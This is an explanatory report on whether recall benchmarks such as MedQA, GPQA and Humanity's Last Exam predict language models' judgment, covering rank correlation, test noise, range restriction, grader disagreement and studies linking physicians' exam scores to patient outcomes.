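# Do Knowledge Benchmarks Predict How Well Language Models Make Decisions?

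## What recall tests and judgment tasks ask of a model

Large language models learn patterns from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Developers, buyers and journalists compare them mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set way of scoring the answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks test knowledge, with questions from medical licensing exams, graduate science or specialist areas of history and law. But people also use these models to help make decisions. A patient may ask whether a symptom can wait until Monday, or a manager with time for only two of five problems may ask which two to choose. Knowledge scores are often the easiest to find when choosing a model for such work, but they may not be the right ones to use.

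A *recall benchmark* is a fixed set of questions, usually with one correct answer each, that mainly tests whether a model knows facts. Exam-style tests are one example. A *judgment task* requires a model to weigh facts, risks and priorities to choose an action or give advice.

### How a recall benchmark works

A recall item consists of a question, an answer that experts accept as correct, and a rule for comparing the model's answer with it. Multiple choice is the simplest format, because a short program can check whether the model gave the right letter. The benchmark score is usually accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

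The usual example in medicine is MedQA, whose questions come from professional licensing exams in the United States, China and Taiwan. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) counts 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese. A typical question describes a patient in a few lines and then offers several diagnoses or treatments. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is much broader, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine. Its questions range from elementary to professional level.

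GPQA Diamond is smaller and harder, with 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answer about 65% correctly, while people outside it get about 34% even with web access. The version in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of benchmarks in a common format, gives credit only for an exact match with the correct letter, so a model that reasons well but makes a mistake at the last step scores zero, while a lucky guess gets full credit.

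*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was meant to be harder still. It contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went forward. Some 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions, which then went through two rounds of expert review. The rules excluded open-ended questions and anything that depended on subjective interpretation, which makes the answers easier to score but also removes most of what a judgment task would contain.

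All these tests reward guessing. With four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and a blank earns nothing, so a model that wants the best score should never leave a blank. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, changed the incentive. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each needs a short, precise answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model has no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score is

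$$100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of questions on which the model abstained. The scale runs from −100 to 100.

A model that answers 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong scores 0. One that gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on the other 50 scores 30, despite producing fewer correct answers. Ignoring partial credit, giving an answer that has probability *q* of being right changes the expected tally by *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, which is positive only when *q* is above one half. So the test includes one small decision, whether to answer, and models differ widely in how often they guess. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of the 36 models they tested.

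### Scores in late 2026

Scores on tests like these tend to climb quickly. In January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam, at 8%. Early scores were low partly because the organisers had excluded questions that models at the time could answer. Even so, Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% before the end of that year.

Scores on AA-Omniscience rose sharply in about a year. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, lists Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, at 67, with 79% of answers correct, even though it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

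Leading models now score close to the maximum on the older tests. They had already passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025. R&D World reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 94.1 on GPQA Diamond, and that Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated and plans to stop reporting it. On a saturated test, the top models get nearly everything right, so the remaining differences between them are small and may come from ambiguous questions as much as from knowledge. Such a test can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but it is of little use for choosing among the models that have.

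When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, they wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. They distinguished structured academic problems from open-ended ones, and deciding what to do about a patient is usually open-ended.

### One fact, two questions

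A heart attack does not always cause chest pain, and heart attacks without chest pain are more common in people with diabetes. An examiner could test recall of this fact with an item like the following.

> Which of these conditions makes it more likely that a heart attack will occur without chest pain?
> (A) Asthma (B) Long-standing diabetes (C) Migraine (D) An underactive thyroid

The answer is B. Now put the same fact into an imaginary waiting room.

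> Three people are waiting at a clinic and one clinician is free. Who should go first? A 22-year-old man fell off a bicycle yesterday. He rates his chest pain eight out of ten, and it is at one spot on his ribs that hurts when he presses it. He is breathing easily. A 30-year-old man has cut his hand on broken glass. Pressure has stopped the bleeding. He keeps asking how much longer he has to wait. A 66-year-old woman has felt sick, sweaty and unusually tired since breakfast. She blames last night's fish. Her only regular medicine is metformin.

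Based on the case description, the woman should go first. A model that can answer the exam question has the central fact it needs but may still choose the man with chest pain.

To answer the second question, a model must first notice which details matter. Diabetes is never named, so the model has to infer it from metformin, a common diabetes drug mentioned alongside a plausible story about fish. The phrase "chest pain" does appear, but it describes a patient whose pain has an ordinary explanation. In the exam question, the examiner had already picked out the relevant detail and left out everything else.

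Bad fish may well be the most probable cause of the woman's symptoms, but a model that only names the most probable cause will send her to the back of the queue. The model also needs to estimate roughly how probable the dangerous explanation is and decide whether that probability is high enough to act on.

That depends in turn on the consequences. If the woman is having a heart attack, delay can destroy heart muscle or kill her, whereas waiting twenty more minutes probably won't harm the man with the cut hand. Even an unlikely cause can therefore determine who should be seen first. Decision theory has an exact rule for how likely the cause must be, based on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do.

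The case also gives no pulse, blood pressure, blood sugar level or electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) for the woman, and no oxygen reading for the cyclist, who could have a punctured lung. Someone with good judgment would ask for these and know which of them could change the order. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, so asking for more is never the right response.

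Finally, the model has to choose who goes in first, using incomplete information. "All three should seek medical attention" is true but doesn't help make that choice. The answer also has to include a plan for changing the choice if the electrocardiogram is normal and the cyclist gets short of breath.

The fact still matters, because a model that lacks it could fail the waiting-room question for that reason alone. An observer who saw only the wrong answer could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or used it poorly, and would have to ask the recall question as well.

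The contrast is less sharp in real exams. The licensing exams behind MedQA also describe patients, and Sayed and Schuldt list decision-making among the skills the exams aim to evaluate. An exam item could present the woman on her own and offer "electrocardiogram" as one of four next steps. That item would differ from the waiting-room question in how much of the work the question-writer has done before the model starts. The writer has chosen one patient, removed the irrelevant details and included the right action among the options. The multiple-choice format is not really the difference, since the waiting-room question also has only three possible answers.

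Judgment tasks are also harder to score, because they often have no answer key and evaluators have to build a substitute. OpenAI's HealthBench scores a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. GDPval-AA ranks models on work from 44 occupations through blind pairwise comparisons. Both methods depend on the opinions of whoever writes the criteria or picks the winner, so a low score may reflect bad judgment by the model or an honest disagreement with the graders.

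### Two meanings of a valid test

Whether a recall score can be used to assess judgment is a question of validity, a term from psychological and educational testing. Two kinds of validity matter most.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a written theory test for learner drivers is worded so convolutedly that good readers pass and poor readers fail, it measures reading rather than knowledge of driving. Similarly, a score on medical exam questions may not measure "clinical ability", even when someone presents it that way. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites an audit of 445 benchmarks in which about half came with no evidence of construct validity.

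Predictive validity is the degree to which scores on a test predict performance on a separate task that matters. Measuring it for the theory test would mean checking whether people with higher marks go on to have fewer accidents, which requires data from outside the test.

A test can predict a skill without measuring it directly. A driving theory test might predict accidents quite well because careful people study harder, even though knowing the stopping distance at 50 kilometres an hour prevents few crashes. Similarly, a recall benchmark could identify the models that judge well even if it describes judgment poorly. That might be enough for someone who only wants to choose a good model, but not for someone who wants to know why a model fails or how to improve it.

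### Two expectations

It is reasonable to expect knowledge and judgment to improve together as models get stronger. Judgment depends on knowledge, as the metformin clue shows, and a model with more knowledge will pick up more of the relevant details. Jackson and colleagues make a related point about search tools, which is that a model cannot search well for the meaning of an acronym it does not recognise. The hardest recall tests also require a good deal of reasoning, since Humanity's Last Exam puts particular weight on difficult mathematics. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together. In the leaderboard data that Zhu analysed, all twelve benchmarks correlated positively with one another, including four that stand in for paid professional work. On this view, a recall score is an imperfect but useful guide to judgment, because whatever makes a model better at recall usually makes it better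 at judgment too.

The opposing view is that recall and judgment are separate abilities, and that a developer can improve one without improving the other much. Recall items supply the relevant details and reward a single correct answer, so practice on them does not necessarily teach a model to sort through a messy case or ask a question back. Some recent results fit this view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons of business work (1,800 rating points to 1,785), although Fable leads on AA-Omniscience.

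Neither result settles much. If those ratings follow the usual Elo formula, a lead of 15 points means winning about 52% of comparisons, and Fable more often met the written requirements of the same test. The Epoch finding compares the models with an employee's standard, and all six can fall short of that standard while the one with the most knowledge still does best among them.

The two expectations differ more clearly about how models should rank. If knowledge and judgment grow together, a recall benchmark should rank models in roughly the same order as a judgment task. If they are separate, the two rankings should often disagree, especially among models with close recall scores, which are the models a buyer is usually choosing between.

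## How to tell whether one score predicts another

A researcher can check whether a recall benchmark ranks models in the same order as a judgment task by scoring the same models on both and calculating how closely the two orders match. The result is easy to calculate but much harder to interpret. It can be low because there are too few models, the tests are noisy, or the models are too similar. It can also be high because some other factor affects both scores.

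### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, or ρ (rho), compares two orderings of the same models. Number the models from best to worst on each test, and for each model take the difference *d* between its two positions. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. A value near 0 means that knowing one order is no help in guessing the other.

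Suppose ten models score 95, 93, 91 and so on down to 77 on a recall benchmark, and each scores exactly 40 points lower on a judgment task. Every model keeps its rank, so every *d* is 0 and ρ is 1. The drop is a concern for anyone planning to use these models, but recall scores still predict perfectly which ones do better on the judgment task. Now suppose the best model at recall scores 77 on the judgment task, the next best 79, and so on up to 95 for the worst. The average score is the same on both tests, but the squared differences in rank add up to 330 and ρ is −1.

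A *score drop*, the fall in average score from one test to another, depends on how hard the second test is and how strictly its graders mark. By itself, it does not show whether the models rank in the same order on both tests. If a group of models averages 90% on exam questions and 50% on realistic cases, exam scores may still predict very well which models will do best on the cases.

Rewording a test's questions can lower models' scores while barely changing their ranking. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the original MMLU questions and a version with many words replaced by synonyms. Accuracy was 7.72 percentage points lower on the reworded version, on average. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.98, so only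 two or three of the 253 pairs switched places.

They did the same to AMEGA, which scores free-text answers to 20 clinical cases against medical guidelines. The average score fell less, by only 1.25 points out of 50, but the order of the models changed more, with a tau of 0.89, or about 14 switched pairs. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that paraphrasing questions lowered accuracy but largely preserved the order of the models.

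ρ can be high even when the top model on one test falls several places on the other, which is the change a buyer cares about. If the best of ten models at recall comes fifth on the judgment task and the four behind it each move up one place, the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is 0.88, but a buyer who chose by recall would miss four models with better judgment scores. Something similar happened in *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but the benchmark's second-place model came fifth on the real changes. The scores from fourth to eighth place were so close that small differences could reorder them.

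### Few models

A correlation from ten models would come out differently with another ten, and a confidence interval estimates how differently. The usual method comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher. Correlations cannot go above 1, so the errors around a high one are lopsided, and Fisher's formula stretches the scale to even them out:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

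Here *r* is the correlation and *n* the number of models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the ends of a 95% interval for *z*, and the reverse formula turns them back into correlations:

$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

A correlation of 0.59, which is MedQA's figure in one comparison with clinical work, gives a *z* of 0.68. With ten models, the standard error is 0.38, so the interval for *z* runs from −0.06 to 1.42, and the interval for the correlation runs from −0.06 to 0.89. Adding models narrows these intervals slowly.

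| Models compared | Approximate 95% interval around 0.59 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.06 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.45 to 0.70 |

With ten models, then, the same result could come from a recall test that predicts judgment very well or from one that does not predict it at all. A correlation across ten models has to exceed about 0.63 before its interval excludes zero. Fisher derived the formula for ordinary correlations between scores. The true interval is slightly wider for rank correlations, and the method is rough with only a handful of models.

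Correlations between benchmarks are often calculated from only a few models. In Epoch AI's table of correlations between 17 benchmarks, the median is 0.73, but some pairs may have as few as five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.98. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) introduced software for checking benchmarks against one another and recommends using at least ten models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) followed that advice, running nine published tests of persuasiveness on fifteen models. It still puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Fifteen models are therefore enough to tell strong agreement from none, but not moderate agreement from weak.

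There can also be less evidence than the number of models implies. Models from one developer tend to have similar strengths, so five of them provide less evidence than five unrelated ones. The 421 entries in Zhu's leaderboard data are configurations, and one base model can appear several times under different reasoning settings. One remedy is a bootstrap over model families. The researcher draws whole families at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the correlation, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives an interval for the correlation that accounts for similarities within families.

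None of this accounts for the choice of cases. *RehearsalBench* reports a correlation of 0.92, but only 0.73 without two changes at US banks. When a judgment task has few cases, one or two of them can produce much of the correlation, so it is worth recalculating it with each case left out in turn.

### Noisy tests

A model that takes the same test twice, with fresh questions of the same kind or a reworded prompt, will usually get two different scores. *Reliability* is the share of the differences between models that would reappear on such a repeat:

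$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

A reliability of 1 means no noise, and 0 means nothing else. Noise in either test pulls the correlation between them toward zero, an effect called attenuation. If the errors on the two tests are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

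If a recall benchmark with reliability 0.90 and a judgment task with reliability 0.60 have a true correlation of 0.80, the observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.60), or 0.59. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. A researcher who ignored the noise would therefore conclude that recall accounts for about a third of the variation in judgment, when the true share is nearly two thirds.

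The judgment task is usually noisier than the knowledge test because it has fewer cases, since each one takes an expert's time to write and grade. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a knowledge test with 899 questions, cannot reliably separate models less than about 2 percentage points apart. On a judgment task with 40 cases, a model that would get 70% right over an unlimited number of cases could easily score anywhere from 56% to 84%.

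Adding cases helps. If a test has reliability *R*, a version with *K* times as many comparable cases has reliability

$$R_K = \frac{K R}{1 + (K-1) R}$$

so doubling the cases raises a reliability of 0.60 to 0.75, and it takes six times as many to reach 0.90.

An alternative to this work is to correct for the noise mathematically, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. But the reliabilities are estimates too, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any answer. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tried the correction on two measures of how difficult images are for a model to learn. In 70 of 100 classes of images, it gave an impossible correlation, above 1 or below −1. They suggest correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then by a cautious amount.

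Correcting a correlation for noise can be informative when the tests are highly reliable. Dementaviciute and colleagues considered eight persuasion tests reliable enough, and the average correlation between pairs of these tests was 0.25. The correction raised it only to 0.29, so random error is unlikely to explain why the tests disagree.

Some instability is systematic, so adding cases will not remove it. Li and Ni compared two small models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt, but trailed by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen ahead and hides the effect of the prompt on the order. A recall benchmark may therefore predict a judgment task better when both use the same number of worked examples.

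### A narrow range of models

Correlations also shrink when the models are similar to one another. Assume that recall and judgment correlate at 0.80 across all models, from the weakest to the strongest. Recall then accounts for 64% of the variation in judgment, and the other 36% is scatter from everything else. A buyer who looks only at the leading models might see a quarter of the full spread in recall scores, measured by the standard deviation. Variance goes with the square of the spread, so the part that recall accounts for shrinks to a sixteenth, from 0.64 to 0.04. The scatter stays at 0.36. Recall now accounts for 0.04 out of 0.40, or 10%, and the square root of that is a correlation of about 0.32. In general,

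$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

where *r* is the correlation over the full range and *u* is the narrow spread divided by the full one. The formula assumes that the relationship follows a straight line and that the scatter is equally wide everywhere along it. Neither has to hold for language models, particularly when the strongest are near the top of the scale.

The effect seems to occur in practice. The average correlation between the persuasion tests was 0.35 among ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. However, five models are too few to rule out chance, and some of the most capable ones ranked lower on the manipulative tasks because they refused them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports that accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.21 with estimated capability among models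 in a narrow range of ability.

A correlation can be high just because the study includes some very weak models. If a model with one billion parameters comes last on both tests and a frontier model comes first on both, the scores will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated among the models in between. That correlation is real and useful for choosing among all the models in the study, but choosing among the three best requires the correlation among the best models, which will be lower and, with so few models, much less certain.

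### Common causes and what a test adds

Two tests can agree because of something else that affects both. Larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so recall and judgment could rise together without either depending much on the other. A *partial correlation* estimates how much agreement would remain between tests *x* and *y* among models equal on a third measure, *g*:

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

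The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks in Zhu's data was 0.79. A recall benchmark and a judgment task might correlate at that level, and each might correlate at 0.88 with a general index, such as a model's average over many other benchmarks. The index alone would then produce a correlation of 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.774, between the two. Dividing the remaining 0.016 by 1 − 0.774 gives a partial correlation of about 0.07. Among models with the same general ability, the recall score would be almost useless for predicting judgment.

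The partial correlation is very sensitive to its inputs. It would be 0.42 if the tests correlated with the index at 0.80, 0.14 if they correlated at 0.87, and −0.01 at 0.89. A study would need a great many models to estimate these figures to the second decimal place.

*Incremental validity* is what a test adds to a prediction beyond what other known measures already provide. The usual measure is the gain in *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome that a prediction accounts for:

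$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{index and recall}} - R^2_{\text{index alone}}$$

In the same assumed example, the recall benchmark alone accounts for 62% of the variation in judgment. The index alone accounts for 77.4%, and adding the recall benchmark raises that to 77.5%. So the recall score is a decent guide for a buyer who has only that score, but it adds almost nothing to the index. For the comparison to be fair, the index must leave out the task it is used to predict. Zhu did this by withholding each benchmark in turn.

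*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) ran both kinds of check on 23 models. The models took four well-known tests of everyday common sense, revised versions of those tests, and eight tasks that need common sense, such as working out what somebody with a mistaken belief will do. The study controlled for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and found no statistically significant partial correlations after correcting for multiple comparisons. But with only 23 models and so many controls, it could easily have missed a real link.

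They also fitted a prediction on five families of models and tested it on the sixth. On the mistaken-belief task, adding the common-sense scores raised *R*² from −0.28 to 0.48. A negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. On a task about whether physical events are plausible, *R*² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. On sarcasm, every prediction that used the common-sense scores had a negative *R*². These figures are rough because there were only six families, but they suggest that the same benchmark can improve one prediction a lot and another not at all.

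Removing the effect of a common cause can also reveal agreement between tests. One of the persuasion tests asks models to argue for false claims, which more capable models often decline to do. Model rankings on this test had a correlation of −0.11 with rankings on a test of persuading somebody to eat less meat. Removing the effect of general capability raised the correlation to 0.39.

Two scores can also correlate because the tests share a format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. If a recall benchmark and a judgment task are both multiple choice, part of their correlation may come from skill at multiple choice, and it could weaken when the model has to write advice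 in its own words.

### Who decides what good judgment is

All of these calculations take the judgment scores as given, but someone first has to decide what good judgment would have been in each case, usually by asking experts, writing a rubric or waiting to see what happens.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, November 2026) used experts and a rubric on the same material. The study tested two tools that question patients about their symptoms and advise how urgently to seek care. In the *prompted* tool, the language model GPT-5.2 does the whole job. In the *hybrid* tool, a statistical model sets the urgency level, the questions follow a fixed path, and a language model writes the text. Both tools worked through 40 vignettes, which are short written cases based on real emergency records. Two critical care clinicians then rated the results from 1 to 6 on 13 criteria,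 including the diagnosis, the advice and the clarity of the conversation.

The two clinicians often rated the advice itself differently. Their ratings matched in only 7 of the 40 cases for the prompted tool and 15 for the hybrid one, although they were within one point in about nine cases out of ten. The researchers averaged the two ratings and had large disagreements settled by discussion, but another pair of clinicians might have produced different scores. Two emergency physicians who reviewed the cases later rated both tools somewhat lower, even though they could see the original ratings. All the clinicians knew which tool they were rating, so a good impression of a tool in one case may have affected how they rated it in others.

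A rubric makes the standard explicit, so other people or an AI grader can apply it. AMEGA, for example, uses 1,337 weighted criteria for 135 questions. Its developers still had to choose the criteria and weights, and a good answer they did not anticipate may earn nothing. A grader also has to interpret the wording. Heerschap and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the clinicians' rubric and had it score the same outputs on every point except trust.

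| Average rating, 1 to 6 | Clinicians, prompted tool | Clinicians, hybrid tool | AI grader, prompted tool | AI grader, hybrid tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.75 | 4.63 | 4.54 | 4.24 |
| Triage advice | 5.35 | 4.25 | 5.10 | 4.83 |
| Completeness of summary | 5.93 | 4.75 | 3.70 | 2.40 |
| Clarity | 5.98 | 4.96 | 4.42 | 5.08 |
| Use of medical jargon | 5.83 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 5.47 |

Both rated the prompted tool higher overall, but the AI grader was stricter and its scores for the two tools were much closer. It rated the hybrid tool higher on clarity and jargon. The prompted tool ran on the same model as the AI grader, so the grader could have favoured its own model's style, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, when used as the grader, also rated the prompted tool higher.

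The AI grader and the clinicians agreed poorly on individual cases. For each point on the rubric, the researchers correlated the clinicians' ratings with the grader's across the 40 cases. The average correlation was about 0.19 for both tools, and this overstates the agreement because the researchers ignored minus signs when averaging. The correlations may be low partly because the clinicians gave the prompted tool almost full marks on most points, which left little variation for the grader to match. So the AI grader could be good enough for choosing between these two tools and still be a poor way to find the cases in which a tool gave bad advice.

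Agreement improved when the grader was also given versions of the hybrid tool's output that the clinicians had corrected. For triage advice, the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.73. But the same two clinicians wrote the corrections and gave the ratings the grader was meant to match, so some of the gain may reflect their particular preferences.

Later outcomes, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, are an imperfect way to settle these disagreements because they also depend on the treatment, the patient's other illnesses and how readily a hospital admits people. Heerschap and colleagues considered using admission to intensive care and death as their standard but decided against it. A patient whose symptoms could have been life-threatening may avoid intensive care because somebody treated the symptoms as urgent.

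Luck also affects whether advice looks right. Suppose a model sends 100 people to an emergency department, each with a 5% chance of having a heart attack. About 95 of them won't be having one, and in those cases the advice will look wrong even if sending everyone was the right decision. Over many cases, outcomes can show whether a model's probabilities were about right, but they rarely show what would have happened if it had given different advice.

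Researchers can also compare a model's decision with the one a professional made at the time. Heerschap and colleagues did this for a larger set of 10,030 emergency visits, using the urgency level that a triage nurse had recorded. Unlike the tools, the nurses had seen the patients and had their pulse and blood pressure readings. A mismatch could mean that the tool judged badly or lacked information, or that the nurse was wrong.

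### How often benchmark authors check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the audit of 445 benchmarks that Zhu cites. It began with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Most papers had only one main reviewer. On the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

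The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers. They interpreted "evidence" generously and counted, for example, authors' suggestions that their design captured what users wanted better than earlier ones had. About 35% of the papers compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability, and 31% with a more realistic setting. The latter comparison is the closest the audit comes to predictive validity.

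Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. In the rest, readers can't directly tell whether a gap between two models is larger than the noise. Adding a confidence interval takes very little work, since the authors already have the models' answers to every question and can resample them.

The audit leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences and everything published since 2024. Practice may have improved since then. *RehearsalBench* and Zhu's study both set their criteria before looking at the results, which makes it harder to pick whichever correlation looks best.

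## What exam scores predict about people

Researchers have followed physicians for years after their licensing exams and counted their patients' deaths and complaints. These studies are a large part of why a high score on medical exam questions seems like evidence of competence, even when the test-taker is a language model.

No exam can cover every case a physician will meet, so licensing exams test a sample of medical knowledge. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that licensing bodies accept multiple-choice questions because they expect people who have the knowledge to be able to reason from it to a diagnosis or treatment.

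### Licensing scores and deaths in hospital

*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) examined 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. The 2,525 physicians in charge had all trained abroad and taken Step 2 CK, the clinical knowledge part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for differences between physicians and hospitals, each extra point on the exam was associated with 0.2% lower mortality, and a standard deviation (about 20 points) with 4% lower mortality.

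A newer study, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025), found an effect of similar size in the records of 150,907 patients with one of five common conditions, treated by 1,744 physicians in 170 hospitals. The odds of death were 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in a physician's average score across the exam's three steps (95% interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of these patients died in hospital, so 6% lower odds would mean roughly 1.5 fewer deaths per thousand patients.

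The effect is small partly because patients' deaths depend mostly on things other than the physician. Differences between physicians accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals accounted for another 12%. Even a perfect test of a physician's skill would therefore do little to predict which patients die. The study also cannot rule out that high scorers differ in some way the records missed. Most of its authors work at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam.

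In one study, physicians' exam scores predicted patient outcomes better than ratings from supervisors who had watched them work. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared the ratings physicians received at the end of residency (the years of supervised training after medical school) with their scores on the specialty's certification exam, using data on nearly 7,000 new hospital physicians and about half a million hospital stays. Higher exam scores went with fewer deaths and readmissions, while the ratings had no link with outcomes, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). ABIM, the American Board of Internal Medicine, sets the exam, so it has an interest in the result.

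### Knowledge, decisions and complaints

Data on hospital deaths cannot show which part of an exam predicts outcomes. A 2007 Canadian study comes closer because it scored the same people separately on knowledge and decision-making. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, by Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, followed all 3,424 physicians who took the national clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, patients had filed 1,116 complaints against them. Regulators investigated and upheld 696 of these, and 17.1% of the physicians had at least one upheld complaint.

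The physicians had also taken a two-part written exam. The first part had about 450 multiple-choice questions on medical knowledge. The second had 36 to 40 clinical problems and asked only about decisions where a mistake could affect the patient. For these problems, examiners graded how good each response was rather than looking for a single right answer, and took marks off for harmful actions and omissions. In this report's terms, the first part is a recall benchmark and the second is close to a judgment task.

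The clinical skills exam used actors as patients. Trained physicians watched each candidate take a history, examine the patient and communicate. The candidate then answered short written questions about diagnosis and treatment. For each part of the exam, the table compares the rates of upheld complaints for physicians whose scores were two standard deviations apart. A value of 1.25 means the lower-scoring physicians had a 25% higher rate.

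| Part of the exams | Any upheld complaint (95% interval) | Complaint about quality of care (95% interval) | Reliability of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 1.25 (1.03–1.50) | 1.29 (0.92–1.80) | 0.91 |
| Written clinical decisions | 1.51 (1.25–1.84) | 1.77 (1.25–2.56) | 0.64 |
| Communication with patients | 1.38 (1.18–1.61) | 1.38 (1.03–1.86) | 0.41 |
| History and examination | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) | 1.00 (0.74–1.35) | 0.66 |
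| Diagnosis and treatment after the visit | 1.02 (0.88–1.19) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) | 0.54 |

Knowledge scores predicted complaints, but decision-making scores seem to have predicted them better, especially complaints about quality of care, even though the decision-making scores were much noisier. However, the intervals overlap, and the study did not test how much the decision-making score improves the prediction once the knowledge score is known.

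The last two rows suggest that making a benchmark more realistic may not make it more predictive. Taking a history from an actor is much more like medical work than filling in an answer sheet is, but it predicted nothing here. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the written decision problems worked because their designers had chosen the points where physicians tend to make mistakes that matter. If they are right, choosing the right decisions to test matters more in a judgment task than making the setting realistic.

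Communication was a largely separate skill, with a correlation of only 0.10 between its score and the multiple-choice score. Scoring in the bottom quarter on communication explained a further 9.2% of upheld complaints, beyond what the decision score explained. This is partly because many complaints were about rudeness or poor explanations, so a complaint is only a rough sign of bad clinical judgment.

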